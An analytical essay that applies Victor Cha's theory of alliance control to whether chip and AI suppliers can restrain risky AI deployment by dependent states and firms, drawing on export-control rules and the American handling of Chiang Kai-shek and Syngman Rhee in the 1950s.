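# Can a patron's security and supply ties restrain risky AI deployment by dependent states and firms?

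## Cha's theory of alliance control and how it could apply to AI

Many governments and companies run AI systems on equipment and services that others control. A state may fill its data centres with American chips, which it can buy only while the United States government allows the sale. An AI company may depend on a government for contracts and for permission to sell abroad. If one of them wants to deploy a system that its supplier considers dangerous, the supplier can argue against it or threaten to stop supplying. Scholars of alliances have studied such threats for decades, because great powers have often tried to keep weaker allies out of wars by threatening to cut off aid the allies depended on.

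A patron is the stronger party, which supplies security, technology or money that the other side needs. The client is the state or firm that depends on that supply. Leverage is the patron's power to change the client's conduct by offering supply or threatening to withhold it. Restraint means that the client does not do something it would otherwise have done, because of the patron. A patron can have leverage and never use it, or use it for ends that have little to do with safety, such as keeping chips from a rival or getting better contract terms. Evidence that a client is dependent therefore doesn't prove that anyone restrains it, and a patron may get what it wants without making anything safer.

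### Why a patron ties a troublesome ally closer

The most directly relevant theory comes from Victor Cha, a Georgetown political scientist who spent three years as director for Asian affairs at the US National Security Council. In the article *Powerplay* (2009), Cha asked why the United States made separate two-way alliances with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in the early 1950s, when in Europe it had built NATO, a single alliance with many members. He argued that American planners wanted to control their new allies as well as protect them. He calls an unequal two-way alliance built to give the patron the most control over the client a "powerplay". He later expanded the argument into a book, *Powerplay* (2016).

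Cha's theory starts from the American fear of what scholars call entrapment, in which an ally drags a state into a conflict it does not want. Chiang Kai-shek in Taiwan and Syngman Rhee in South Korea were valuable allies because they were staunch anti-communists, but each also hoped to reunite a divided country by force. American officials cared most about Europe, and they worried that one of these men would start a war on the Asian mainland and leave the United States to fight it.

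A state with that worry would normally keep its distance. In *Powerplay* (2016), a Carnegie Council talk, Cha explained why the administrations of Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower thought they could not. They believed in the domino theory, the idea that if one small country fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. In Cha's account, the communist victory in China in 1949 shook American domestic politics but did not change strategy much. The North Korean invasion of June 1950 then made officials see small places on the edge of Asia as connected to the places they cared about. From then on, if Chiang or Rhee got into trouble, Washington would feel obliged to rescue him, even if he had caused the trouble himself.

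So the United States moved closer instead. It promised to defend both governments and gave them so much political, economic and military help that they became dependent on it. It could then "titrate" that help, as Cha puts it, raising or lowering the amount whenever an ally looked ready to act alone. In one of Cha's archival examples, Eisenhower refused to approve a shipment of planes until Chiang promised to stop funding guerrillas in Burma. Cha calls the defence commitment the "front end" of the powerplay. The "back end" is the use of the resulting dependence to control the ally, which he grants worked only some of the time.

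Cha's theory contains a tension that matters a good deal for AI. The domino theory made the patron hold on to its clients, but it also gave them reason to doubt that the patron would ever let them go. Chiang could reason that if Washington feared falling dominoes, it would not abandon Taiwan over some guerrillas. The domino theory therefore gave clients a lot of reverse leverage, which is a client's power over a patron that needs it. Titration partly avoids this problem because a patron that adjusts shipments can delay the next planes without threatening to leave.

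Cha argues that the best form of tie depends on who wants to control whom. A great power that wants to control a small ally does better with a bilateral tie, because in a many-member body it has to consult, wait and accept committee decisions, which dilutes its influence over any one small member. Small powers that want to restrain a great power do better in a many-member body, where together they can hold it to common rules.

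| Who seeks control | Through a two-way tie | Through a many-member body |
|---|---|---|
| A great power over a small one | Effective and quick: the small power faces the great one alone | Slow and messy: the other members dilute the great power's influence |
| Small powers over a great one | Weak: each has little to withhold | Effective: common rules bind the great power |

Cha was partly arguing against the view, common among scholars of international institutions, that the best way to restrain a state is to embed it in multilateral organisations. He accepts this view for cases like a rising China or an overly powerful United States, but argues that it fails when the state is small.

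American control went well beyond aid. *Powerplay* lists American limits on the weapons Taiwan could acquire, the American military's right until 1960 to put down domestic disturbances in Japan without Japanese consent, and American control over South Korea's use of force. Leaders in Japan, Korea and Taiwan also gained standing at home from being close to Washington, so a quarrel with the patron hurt them politically as well as materially. In another article, Cha calls this arrangement "tight bilateralism", a formal network of treaties that worked as an informal hierarchy.

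Control had more than one purpose. In Japan in the early 1950s, the United States wanted to steer the recovery of the region's only potential great power, and nobody feared that Japan would start a war. The book's conclusion extends the theory to Spain, Germany and Israel. According to the Washington Free Beacon's review, *The Game of Alliances*, the United States used a powerplay with Spain to gain access to bases and with Israel to block the sale of advanced military equipment to an adversary. The Israeli case is the closest example in Cha's own work to a modern technology control.

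Historians and political scientists have disputed Cha's account of why the alliances took this shape. The main scholarly reply is an article by Yasuhiro Izumikawa (2020) in *International Security*. He cites American records showing that the Eisenhower administration pursued a multilateral pact in the western Pacific after the bilateral treaties were in place, and he argues that the United States wanted one until the early 1960s. In his account, the allies were responsible for much of the bilateral pattern. Each pressed for a strong tie to the United States because that gave far more security than ties to its neighbours could, and the better its American tie became, the less it wanted the others. Cha dismissed an earlier American proposal, the Pacific Ocean pact of 1950–51, as "window dressing", but Izumikawa's evidence from the later 1950s is harder to dismiss. Francis Sempa, reviewing Cha's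 book *Powerplay* in the *Asian Review of Books*, objects more bluntly that states normally form bilateral alliances and NATO is the exception, so the Asian pattern needs no special theory.

These criticisms seriously weaken the claim that American officials designed the system for control, but do much less to weaken the claim that the system gave them control once it existed. Izumikawa himself accepts that bilateral ties served American interests better than a multilateral pact would have, and notes that South Korea let the United States keep command of its forces after the 1953 ceasefire. The second claim is the one that matters for AI. American firms sell chips to make money, and hardly anyone would say that the trade began as a scheme to restrain the buyers, but a tie formed for other reasons can still give one side leverage over the other.

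### Chips, models and licences

Modern AI systems are models, which are very large mathematical functions. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Training and running a model both take computing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised AI chips that operators install by the thousand in data centres. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time.

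A supplier's power to cut off a client depends on what it has already handed over. If a client uses a model hosted on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor that use and quickly close the account. If the client rents chips, the data centre's owner can end the lease. A client that owns its chips is in a stronger position, because the chips keep running after new shipments stop, and the patron can withhold only later generations, replacements and support. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, because the weights are public and anyone with enough compute can run a copy.

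Governments become involved through export controls. An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item or technology to a foreign country or person. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences for advanced chips. A licence system can try to control who gets a chip or what the holder does with it. These two aims are easy to confuse because a refusal looks the same in either case.

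American chip rules have mostly been of the first kind. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, a note by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarises guidance on one central provision. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Lawyers call this an end-user control, and it applies wherever the company itself is located and whatever the computing is for.

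Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 as an "end-use" control on chips in data centres that provide significant compute to companies from those same countries. The use it controls is serving a particular kind of customer, rather than risky conduct. A data centre that rents its chips to a hospital in Shanghai could need a licence, while one that runs reckless software for its own government would not need one on that ground. Such rules are mainly meant to prevent diversion, the passing of controlled chips or models to a user the licence does not allow. Renting out chips by remote access achieves the same result without moving any hardware.

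Licences can still carry detailed conditions. A US rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, caps shipments of a product at half the volume the seller ships to US customers. It also requires the buyer to check its customers' identities and block remote access by unauthorised parties. A government that can write such conditions into a licence could in principle add one about testing a system before use.

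The nearest approach so far came in January 2025, with a regulation known as the AI Diffusion Rule. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, also by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that the rule offered the most advanced American models and large clusters of chips to buyers and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures. The law firm Pillsbury notes that it also added controls on the weights of advanced models. A summary on JD Supra specifies that these controls applied to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, and mentions "baseline security obligations" for approved data centres. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Even at its most ambitious, the system rewarded safeguards around the technology but did not extend to judging what clients deployed.

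### What carries over to AI, and what does not

Risky deployment means using an AI system in a way that could seriously harm people outside the deployer's own organisation. For example, an air defence force might let software decide when to fire along a disputed border, giving officers a few seconds to object. A national electricity company might let an AI agent control the switching of a grid that also supplies the country next door, without testing the agent under fault conditions. Chiang and Rhee were likewise able to make decisions whose consequences could fall on other people.

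Cha's theory applies only if the patron fears that the client will act recklessly. In his cases, that fear came from the patron's obligation to defend the client, since a war begun by Taiwan would become an American war. Few AI deployments involve such an obligation. No chip supplier has promised to rescue a customer's power grid, for example, so the harm would have to reach the patron in other ways. An accident could cross a border, or criminals could use a system released by the client against people in the patron's country. Air defence is an exception, because the patron could still be entrapped in the original sense. If the client is also a military ally, software that fires on the wrong aircraft can start the kind of war that worried Eisenhower.

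Cha's theory also requires a reason why the patron cannot walk away. The most likely modern counterpart of the domino theory is the fear that a client that cannot get American chips will turn to China, and that others will follow. In the press release for the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) described the United States as "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes, in the same sentence as its promise to keep sensitive technology from being exploited. The release did not say that a disappointed customer would buy Chinese chips, so the parallel is an inference. If it holds, the United States faces the tension Cha describes, because a patron that measures success by how many countries use its technology has a strong reason to stay close to its clients and only a weak reason to punish them.

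Cha's table suggests that the United States would prefer to deal with chip buyers separately if it wanted control over them, while middle-sized states that wanted a say over American AI would do better in a group.

Cha's theory fits AI least well at the first step of restraint, when the patron has to notice what its client is doing. Cha's clients threatened acts of war, which are hard to hide because armies have to mass and guerrillas have to cross a frontier. An AI deployment can be a change of settings. The same chips can run a weather model one day and a targeting system the next, with no visible difference from outside the building and similar power use. Whether a deployment is reckless may depend on how long an officer has to review a target, or on whether anyone ran a test. A patron could base its pressure over a border raid on an agreed fact, but with an AI deployment it may first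 have to argue about whether anything dangerous is happening.

The client also has less at stake with chips. Taiwan and South Korea depended on the United States for survival, whereas a government that lost access to new chips would lose money, time and prestige but would survive. The president also has less control over the supply. Eisenhower could withhold planes that his own government was giving away, but chips belong to companies that want to sell them. A president who blocks a sale takes revenue from an American firm, which then has good reason to object.

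An AI supplier may be better placed than Cold War Washington in one respect. When a client uses a frontier model that runs on the developer's servers, each request passes through the supplier's systems. The closest analogue in Cha's cases is American control of South Korea's forces. Even so, the supplier sees what the client asks the model but may not learn what the client does with the answer.

### A simple model of the threat

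The simple arithmetic model below helps show which facts matter. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has estimated the actual values for a real case.

Let B be what the client gains by going ahead with a deployment. Let L be what it would lose if the patron cut supply, after it had found what substitutes it could. Let p be the chance that the patron both sees the deployment and punishes it. A client that weighs these things coolly holds back if

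p × L > B.

If p = 0.3, L = 10 and B = 2, the expected loss is 3, which is more than the benefit of 2, so the client holds back. If the client then finds other suppliers for part of what it needs and L falls to 5, the expected loss is 1.5 and the client goes ahead. The tipping point is at about L = 6.7, so the client only has to reduce its potential loss by about a third, without becoming independent. Building or buying alternatives so that a cut-off would hurt less is called hedging, and in this example a modest amount is enough to make the threat fail.

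Inducements fit the same formula. If the patron offers extra chips for as long as it sees no breach, the client would lose those too if the patron saw one, so L rises by their value.

A patron's threat to cut supply is credible if the client's act would harm the patron more than the cut-off would. This test is rough because cutting supply after a one-off act cannot undo it and serves mainly to warn others. A deployment that runs for months is a better target because there is still harm to prevent.

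This condition also affects p, which is the chance that the patron would notice the deployment multiplied by the chance that it would then act. If those chances are 0.6 and 0.5, p is 0.3. Suppose the deployment would do the patron harm worth 4, while a complete cut-off would make it lose 6 in sales and influence. A client that works this out will conclude that the patron would never go through with the cut-off, so p drops to about zero and L = 10 does not deter it. With a half cut-off, the patron would lose 3, which is less than the harm of 4. If the client is sure that this smaller penalty would follow discovery, p is 0.6, L is 5, and the expected loss is back up to 3, so the client holds back. A small threat that the patron would carry out can therefore restrain the client more than a large one that it would not, which is a plausible explanation for why Cha's patrons adjusted aid in increments.

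The formula also depends on clients expecting to keep their supply if they don't deploy, and they may doubt that. With the original numbers, a client might see a 15 per cent chance of losing its chips even if it doesn't deploy, for example because of a trade dispute or a change of president. Deploying would then raise that chance only from 15 to 30 per cent. The added expected loss would be 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, which is less than the gain of 2, so the client would deploy. A patron that cuts supply for many different reasons therefore has less power to stop a dangerous deployment.

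### Five questions to ask of any case

Real governments do not behave like the two calculating actors in the model, and the best corrective is the political scientist Jeremy Pressman's work on how allies try to restrain each other. In his doctoral thesis, *Leashes or lemmings?*, Pressman (2002) found that the success of these attempts depended on a combination of capabilities, interests and communication. This combination explained three British and American decisions of the 1950s, over Iran, Indochina and the Suez Canal, better than raw power, alliance norms or public opinion did. He also found that some states form alliances specifically to restrain the new ally, which supports Cha's general idea even if one doubts his account of Asian history.

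Pressman's later book, *Warring Friends*, focuses more on what happens inside the stronger state. Strong allies do not always get their way. In 1956 the United States opposed the British and French attack on Egypt, but they went ahead anyway. Pressman argues that a powerful ally has to mobilise its power and often relies on talk instead: "merely being heavy is not enough to force allies in line." In his cases the powerful ally mobilised when its partner had not deceived it, its own leaders agreed with one another, and the matter served its highest security goals. If it was trying to restrain its partner, it might also have to supply an alternative to the policy it wanted to stop. In the 1991 Gulf War the United States used inducements and threats to keep Israel from retaliating against Iraq, and Israel stayed out.

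Two of Cha's definitions are useful for AI. First, restraint succeeds when the ally drops the policy, modifies it or accepts a substitute, so a client that keeps its targeting software but adds a proper human review would count as a success. Second, an ally that restrains never threatens force against its partner. Its tools are supply and the channels for monitoring and bargaining that the relationship provides.

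Pressman wrote about military policy between allied states, and a chip buyer or an AI company may be neither a state nor an ally. His conditions still correspond well to the terms of the model. Together, the conditions and terms provide five questions to ask about any case.

1. Can the client replace the supply? This fixes L, and it is Pressman's "capabilities" seen from the client's end. The answer depends on whether the patron controls a service it can switch off or only the next shipment of hardware.

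2. Can the patron see the conduct? This is half of p. Pressman's condition that the ally has not deceived the patron belongs here, and for AI it is a demanding one, since a patron may know where every chip is and still not know what runs on it.

3. Would the patron carry out the threat? This is the other half of p. It depends on what a cut-off would cost the patron, on whether its leaders are united, and on whether they have made the demand clear enough for the client to know what would set off the penalty.

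4. Is restraint what the patron wants? The model assumes that the deployment harms the patron. In practice the patron may want the client to buy more, to shun China or to deploy faster, and then all its leverage pushes some other way. In Pressman's terms the matter has to rank among its highest security goals.

5. How much does the client want to act? This is B. A government that thinks its survival is at stake will put up with losses that would stop one looking for a commercial edge. A good substitute lowers B, because the client gives up less by holding back.

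Strength on one question does not always make up for weakness on another. A larger potential loss can offset a client's strong wish to act, up to a point. But p is the chance that the patron sees the deployment multiplied by the chance that it then punishes it, so if either is zero, p × L is zero however dependent the client is. And if the answer to the fourth question is no, the client may face heavy pressure, but no pressure to be careful.

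## Taiwan and South Korea in the 1950s

Cha built his theory on Taiwan and South Korea, and the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published many of the American government's secret papers about both in the series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. In these telegrams, plans and minutes, officials frankly discuss among themselves what they might do to an ally who would not listen. The series is a better guide to what the United States tried than to why its allies gave way, because it covers American opinions of Chiang Kai-shek and Syngman Rhee far more fully than what the two men told their own staffs.

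### Chiang's guerrillas, islands and treaty

Chiang lost the Chinese civil war in 1949 and moved his government to Taiwan, but he still claimed to rule all of China and meant to return by force. His soldiers kept the war going. Remnants of his army in northern Burma raided across the Chinese border with money from Taiwan, and garrisons on Quemoy, Matsu and other small islands, some only a few miles from the mainland, could harass the coast. In his *Powerplay* talk, Cha described meetings at which Eisenhower openly worried that Chiang wanted to pull the United States into a nuclear war with China.

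The planes that Eisenhower withheld over the guerrillas in Burma were good leverage. Chiang wanted them, a delay did the United States little harm, and nobody had to threaten to abandon Taiwan. Chiang promised to stop funding the guerrillas, but the problem persisted. An airlift in 1953 and 1954 brought several thousand fighters and family members to Taiwan, while thousands of others stayed in the hills, and a second airlift followed in 1961. Washington was also in an awkward position, because the CIA had armed these same men in 1951 to distract China from the war in Korea.

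Chiang's larger aim was a formal defence treaty. American officials hesitated because a treaty might protect him while he provoked China. The talks sped up after Chinese artillery began shelling Quemoy in September 1954, and the two governments signed in December. The administration sent the *Mutual Defense Treaty with the Republic of China* to the Senate, describing it as "defensive and mutual in character". It also enclosed notes that the two foreign ministers had exchanged on 10 December, which recorded "agreed understandings" about how the treaty would work.

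The notes gave the United States its control by requiring joint agreement for any use of force from Chiang's territory, except in emergency self-defence. They also limited his freedom to move jointly built forces off Taiwan if that would leave the island much harder to defend. In return, the United States promised to defend Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores islands, though the promise did not automatically cover Quemoy and Matsu.

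The United States then tried to persuade Chiang to give up the offshore islands. In January 1955 Chinese Communist troops captured one of the northern islands, and the United States persuaded Chiang to leave the neighbouring Dachen group by offering naval cover for the withdrawal. In April Eisenhower sent Walter Robertson, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, and Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to Taipei to propose a similar withdrawal from Quemoy and Matsu. In return, the American navy would help to blockade the nearby Chinese coast. Chiang refused. The envoys had threatened no penalty for refusing, and he kept both the islands and his American aid.

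By 1958 Chiang had put roughly a third of his ground forces on the offshore islands, despite the notes. If the United States let Quemoy fall, it would now lose a large part of the army that defended Taiwan, which gave Chiang more reverse leverage than the islands' own value did. China began a heavy bombardment that August. The book chapter *China versus the United States* observes that attacks on the islands necessarily involved the United States as Taiwan's main patron. American warships escorted supply convoys most of the way to Quemoy, and Washington sent Chiang's air force new missiles.

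In October John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, flew to Taipei and obtained a joint communiqué in which Chiang's government declared that the principal means of freeing the mainland would be its political principles "and not the use of force". Chiang kept the islands and gained weapons. The word "principal" left open the use of force as a secondary means, but he had publicly moved further from the idea of reconquest than ever before.

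### Rhee's plan to march north

By the spring of 1953 the Korean War had been in a stalemate for nearly two years. The United Nations Command (UNC), the American-led force that had fought for South Korea since 1950, was close to an armistice with North Korea and China. Rhee hated the terms, which would leave Korea divided and Chinese troops in the north. He talked openly of "marching north" to unite the country.

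On 21 April Rhee called in every available general and urged them to plan an independent campaign in case a truce came without unification. The CIA (1953) reported that he believed the American army would have to support a South Korean offensive. He didn't expect to beat the Chinese army alone, so his plan depended on entrapping the United States.

General Mark Clark, who led the UNC, assessed Rhee's options in a telegram to Washington, *The Commander in Chief, United Nations Command (Clark) to the Joint Chiefs*. He expected any South Korean ground attack to be limited and short, because the Americans controlled the flow of ammunition and supplies. At a meeting in Washington on 29 May, General Lawton Collins, the army's chief of staff, gave Clark's estimate as "about three days". But Clark also listed actions that limiting ammunition would not stop. Rhee could keep up guerrilla raids indefinitely,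 call strikes among the Korean workers who ran the Americans' ports, refuse to leave the demilitarised zone, or release North Korean prisoners from the UNC's camps.

American commanders had already prepared for a break. In an April telegram, later published by the Office of the Historian, Clark described plans for a progressive limit on supplies to the South Korean army and, if the government broke down, for the "placing of Rhee in protective custody". On 4 May, General Maxwell Taylor, who commanded the American army on the ground, wrote a fuller version, *Outline Plan Everready* (Taylor, 1953). It covered three conditions: South Korean troops might stop responding to orders, act independently, or turn on UN forces. The measures started with a talk to the South Korean chief of staff, followed by a warning that supplies depended on full compliance. Disobedient units would then stop receiving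 fuel and munitions and lose their artillery and air support. The last steps were arrests and a military government in the name of the UN.

The officials who met on 29 May had to decide whether to take over the Korean government. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion*, Robertson asked whether doing so would put the United States in the position of an aggressor, and whether American forces could simply leave instead. Collins answered that a withdrawal would be very dangerous if the Communists attacked during it. A third option was a defence treaty, which Eisenhower had decided against the week before. Admiral Duncan thought a treaty might be worth granting to keep Rhee in line. Collins preferred to arrest Rhee, because a treaty would be "an open admission on our part that Rhee has the whip hand". A State Department official named Johnson suggested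 promising only to negotiate a treaty, so that Washington could "continue to use this as a pressure point".

Eisenhower changed his mind and accepted Johnson's version. In *The Chief of Staff United States Army (Collins)*, Collins (1953) sent Clark the terms. The United States would open treaty talks at once if Rhee gave assurances that he would stop agitating against the armistice, cooperate in carrying it out, and leave his forces under Clark's command until both governments agreed otherwise. In a separate telegram, Collins ruled out a UN military government but left Clark free to take other steps to protect his troops.

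The record so far does not fit easily with the view that the treaty was mainly a tool of control. Rhee had wanted a treaty, but Washington refused until he made credible threats. It then offered one as a way to control him, as Cha's theory predicts, but did so because the other ways of controlling him looked worse.

### The prisoner release and its reward

In a telegram of 30 May, *The Commander in Chief Far East (Clark) to the Joint Chiefs*, Clark predicted that Rhee "will threaten before he acts". A week later Eisenhower (1953), in his *Letter to President Syngman Rhee of Korea*, promised to negotiate a treaty once an armistice was in place. This was slower than the offer Collins had described, and Rhee would have to give up his best leverage before Eisenhower had to keep the promise.

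The dispute over prisoners gave Rhee a way to act. Thousands of captured North Koreans did not want to go home, and Rhee wanted them freed. Under the draft armistice, a neutral commission would hold them, with Indian troops as guards, while Communist representatives tried to persuade them to return. Before dawn on 18 June 1953, about 25,000 walked out of four UNC camps, and within days the total reached about 27,000. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes the UNC's statement that the top levels of the South Korean government had secretly planned the escape and that South Korean guards had colluded. Staff officers at the talks had just agreed that day on every paragraph of the armistice, but the Communist side suspended work on the remaining details.

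The CIA's *The Release of North Korean Prisoners of War* (1953), written that day, notes that the agency's analysts had previously identified a prisoner release as one of Rhee's possible tactics. Foreseeing it did not help the Americans, because the guards were Rhee's own soldiers and could open the gates without the ammunition that the Americans controlled.

Washington now had four choices: sign the armistice without Rhee, wait, remove him, or leave Korea. Clark, Collins, Robertson and two ambassadors met on 24 June. Clark (1953) reported in *The Commander in Chief, United Nations Command (Clark)* that they agreed an early armistice was most desirable and that, if Rhee would not yield, he should be told that UN forces would leave Korea. But at a meeting recorded in another *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* from the Office of the Historian, a State Department official reported that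 most congressional leaders would rather keep trying to persuade Rhee than sign without him. According to the series' *Scope of the Coverage*, the administration again considered intervening against him but chose negotiation.

An army historian writes on the site Korean War Online that South Korea depended heavily on American economic, financial and military support. But a truce would be worth little if Rhee fought on alone or kept creating incidents, and the United States had too much invested in Korea to abandon it lightly. This was an example of the domino problem. Leaving was the threat that would have hurt Rhee most, but because South Korea relied so heavily on American support, carrying it out would also have thrown away what three years of war had defended.

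Robertson spent about two weeks in Seoul. On 2 July he gave Rhee a written offer (Office of the Historian, 1953). The United States was "prepared immediately to begin negotiations" on a treaty, would help South Korea maintain about 20 army divisions, and would fund an economic aid programme. Rhee replied a week later in *The President of the Republic of Korea (Rhee) to the Assistant Secretary* (Rhee, 1953). He dropped his demand that Chinese troops leave and Korea unite before any armistice, and agreed to keep the remaining prisoners in custody. "Although we cannot sign truce, we shall not obstruct it," he wrote, so long as nothing done under it threatened South Korea's survival.

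Robertson (1953) complained to Washington that Rhee's letter agreed only by implication to leave South Korean forces under the UN Command. Rhee also asked for "moral and material support" if talks failed and his army tried to unify the country itself. In talks on 21 July, his ministers hinted that the whole deal might collapse without that support (Office of the Historian, 1953). Washington still refused, and in a later letter it told Rhee that the president could give no "blanket commitment in advance" to such a campaign (Office of the Historian). The deal didn't collapse. The UN Command, North Korea and China signed the armistice on 27 July without South Korea, and Rhee let it stand.

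Rhee's threats in April and May had already won him the offer of a treaty before he released the prisoners. Washington had held the treaty back until he became dangerous, which taught him that threats brought concessions. The release made the matter urgent and brought a senior envoy to Seoul with an offer of immediate talks, whereas Eisenhower's letter had promised talks later. Rhee still failed to get the treaty "signed, sealed and delivered" before the armistice, which Clark had thought was his main goal. Ambassador Ellis Briggs (1953), in *The Ambassador in Korea (Briggs) to the Department of State*, doubted that anyone could predict the effect of a last-minute offer and suggested that an earlier one, with assurances on aid and consultation, would have had better prospects.

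### The treaty and the price of command

The treaty that the United States and South Korea signed in October 1953 was narrower than the one Rhee wanted. In May, Briggs had warned in a telegram that Rhee's terms would leave him free to act in the north "under shelter of US defense guarantee" (Office of the Historian, 1953). Dulles accordingly chose a weaker model, accepting only the kind of treaty that the United States had with the Philippines or with Australia and New Zealand (Young, 1953). He opposed NATO's formula because it gave the president extra powers to treat an attack on an ally like an attack on American territory.

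American commanders did not rely on the treaty to restrain Rhee. Later that October, the same month the United States signed its promise to defend South Korea, they revised their contingency plan. Scott summarised the countermeasures in *Revised plan Ever Ready*. They included grounding the South Korean air force and bombing selected South Korean ammunition points. The commander on the ground could also recommend a naval blockade, a freeze on the government's foreign currency and an end to recognition of Rhee. Planners meant most of these measures for use if relations turned openly hostile. Pressman's definition of restraint excludes force against a partner, so the planned use of force was a fallback in case restraint failed, and the United States never carried it out.

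Washington used the delay before the treaty entered into force to press Rhee to cooperate. In a July 1953 letter, Robertson told him that Senate leaders expected to approve the treaty, provided confidence in his cooperation did not deteriorate further (Office of the Historian, 1953). Vice President Richard Nixon visited Seoul that November, and the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, Korea, Volume XV, Part 2* lists "Rhee's promise not to act unilaterally" in its contents.

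The larger bargain came in November 1954, in the Agreed Minute. In one draft (Office of the Historian, 1954), South Korea agreed to keep its forces under the UN Command's operational control, the authority to direct forces in the field, as long as the command had responsibilities for defending the country. In another draft (Office of the Historian, 1954), the United States offered up to $700 million in economic and military aid for fiscal year 1955. Rhee also had to accept American limits on the size of his forces and measures for running his economy.

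Rhee fought over the wording of American commitments to the end. In October, he asked the Americans to remove the phrase "by all peaceful means" from their promise to support Korean unification (telegram, Office of the Historian, 1954). They refused. In November, they also defended the words "in violation of the armistice" in another commitment (a second telegram, Office of the Historian, 1954). Both phrases made it harder for Rhee to start a war and then claim that Washington had agreed to help.

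Pressure worked more directly in a smaller dispute that autumn. The UN forces needed South Korean currency, the hwan, to pay their local costs, and Rhee had stopped advancing it. The Americans began to sell fuel for hwan and to pay their Korean workers in American currency. Rhee then resumed the advances. An American official, in a telegram published by the Office of the Historian (1954), concluded that Rhee was "by no means insensitive to determined US action when taken", and regretted that the steps had not come sooner. Rhee lost his leverage because the Americans had found another source of hwan, and they had not needed to cut off anything vital.

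*Inclusion of the Republic of Korea in the US Defense Perimeter* (Yungblud and Sadakov, 2021) finds that conflict between the two governments grew during 1953 and 1954, and that Rhee's dependence finally forced him to comply. That is a fair account of who gave way in November 1954, but it understates what Rhee received. The control was also expensive to maintain. In August 1957, American officials put the cost of supporting South Korea's forces at more than $700 million a year (National Security Archive, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 334th Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1957).

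### Could either man have attacked alone?

If Chiang and Rhee were too weak to attack, the fact that they didn't attack proves little about the patron's influence.

Chiang's case is weaker evidence of American restraint than Rhee's. To retake the mainland, Chiang would have needed American ships, aircraft and fuel to carry an army across about a hundred miles of sea and supply it against a far larger enemy. The joint-agreement notes may therefore have forbidden something he could not have done anyway. Rhee already had a large army in contact with the enemy, but it depended on American ammunition, and Clark's estimate of three days suggests that an offensive north would have stalled.

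A three-day offensive could still have done great damage. Clark noted that any South Korean attack would violate the armistice and could have "serious repercussions". Chinese forces might have struck back at Americans along the same line, which was roughly what Rhee was counting on. Limiting his ammunition kept him from fighting a long war alone, but he could still start a short one that drew in the United States. To prevent that, Washington also had to convince him that it would not rescue him. American officials who met him in June 1953 judged that he clearly understood he could expect no American support unless he cooperated (Office of the Historian, 1953).

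The fairest test is therefore how well the United States restrained Chiang and Rhee from acts they could carry out on their own. Its record on such acts was mixed.

| Episode | What the patron threatened or offered | What the client did | What the client won | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burma guerrillas, from 1953 | Held back aircraft | Promised to end funding; many fighters stayed | The aircraft | Partial restraint |
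| Treaty notes, 1954 | Offered a defence treaty | Accepted joint agreement on the use of force | A guarantee for Taiwan and the Pescadores | Partial: a clear limit that no planned invasion tested |
| Quemoy and Matsu, 1955 | Offered to help blockade the coast | Refused to leave | Kept the islands and his aid | Failure |
| Quemoy crisis, 1958 | Gave escorts and weapons, pressed for a public pledge | Renounced force as the principal means of return | Kept the islands and gained arms | Partial restraint |
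| Prisoners, June 1953 | Promised treaty talks after an armistice; prepared supply cuts in secret | Released about 27,000 men | An urgent American mission with a quicker offer | Failure |
| Armistice, July 1953 | Offered a treaty, aid and 20 divisions | Refused to sign but did not obstruct | The treaty and aid | Clear restraint at a high price |
| Agreed Minute, 1954 | Offered up to $700 million and completion of the treaty | Kept his forces under American-led command | The money and the treaty in force | Clear restraint |

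Rhee's acceptance of the armistice is the strongest case in Cha's favour. Rhee could have wrecked it with raids, strikes and refusals to withdraw, and had shown that he was willing to use such means. He still wanted unification and a war to achieve it, and he stopped obstructing the truce only after weeks of bargaining over what the United States would give in return. This makes it less likely that he stopped simply because he had already freed most of the prisoners he cared about.

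In both failures, the United States could not have stopped its ally by slowing a shipment, because Rhee needed only one night to open the camps and Chiang could stay on Quemoy by doing nothing. The United States had much larger penalties available but was not ready to impose them in either case.

### What rival histories do to the claim

Scholars who disagree with Cha have mostly argued about why Asia got separate two-way alliances. Their explanations bear on control to different degrees.

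In *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?* (2002), the political scientists Christopher Hemmer and Peter Katzenstein emphasize identity. They argue that American officials were comfortable in a multilateral alliance with Europeans because they felt they belonged to a shared community, but were reluctant to join Asians in the same way because they regarded them as different or even inferior. Izumikawa objects that this cannot explain why the Eisenhower administration kept trying to form a multilateral pact in the western Pacific. A policy paper of December 1954 proposed one that would include Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines. Even if Hemmer and Katzenstein are right, this weakens Cha's argument only modestly, because officials who looked down on their Asian allies would have found it easier to plan the arrest of one of them.

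Practical obstacles explain part of the pattern. Dulles had looked into a single Pacific treaty in 1951 and found it "conclusively not practical", according to a record from the Office of the Historian. Britain strongly opposed it, and people in Australia, New Zealand and the Philippines did not want anything that looked like an alliance with Japan. The United States and South Korea even described their own treaty as a step pending a wider system of regional security. Cha countered in his talk that Rhee, Chiang and President Elpidio Quirino of the Philippines each proposed some kind of Asian NATO, and Washington showed little enthusiasm. These facts are consistent if Washington wanted a pact on its own terms, with Japan taking on much of the burden, but did not want one in which Rhee and Chiang could act together.

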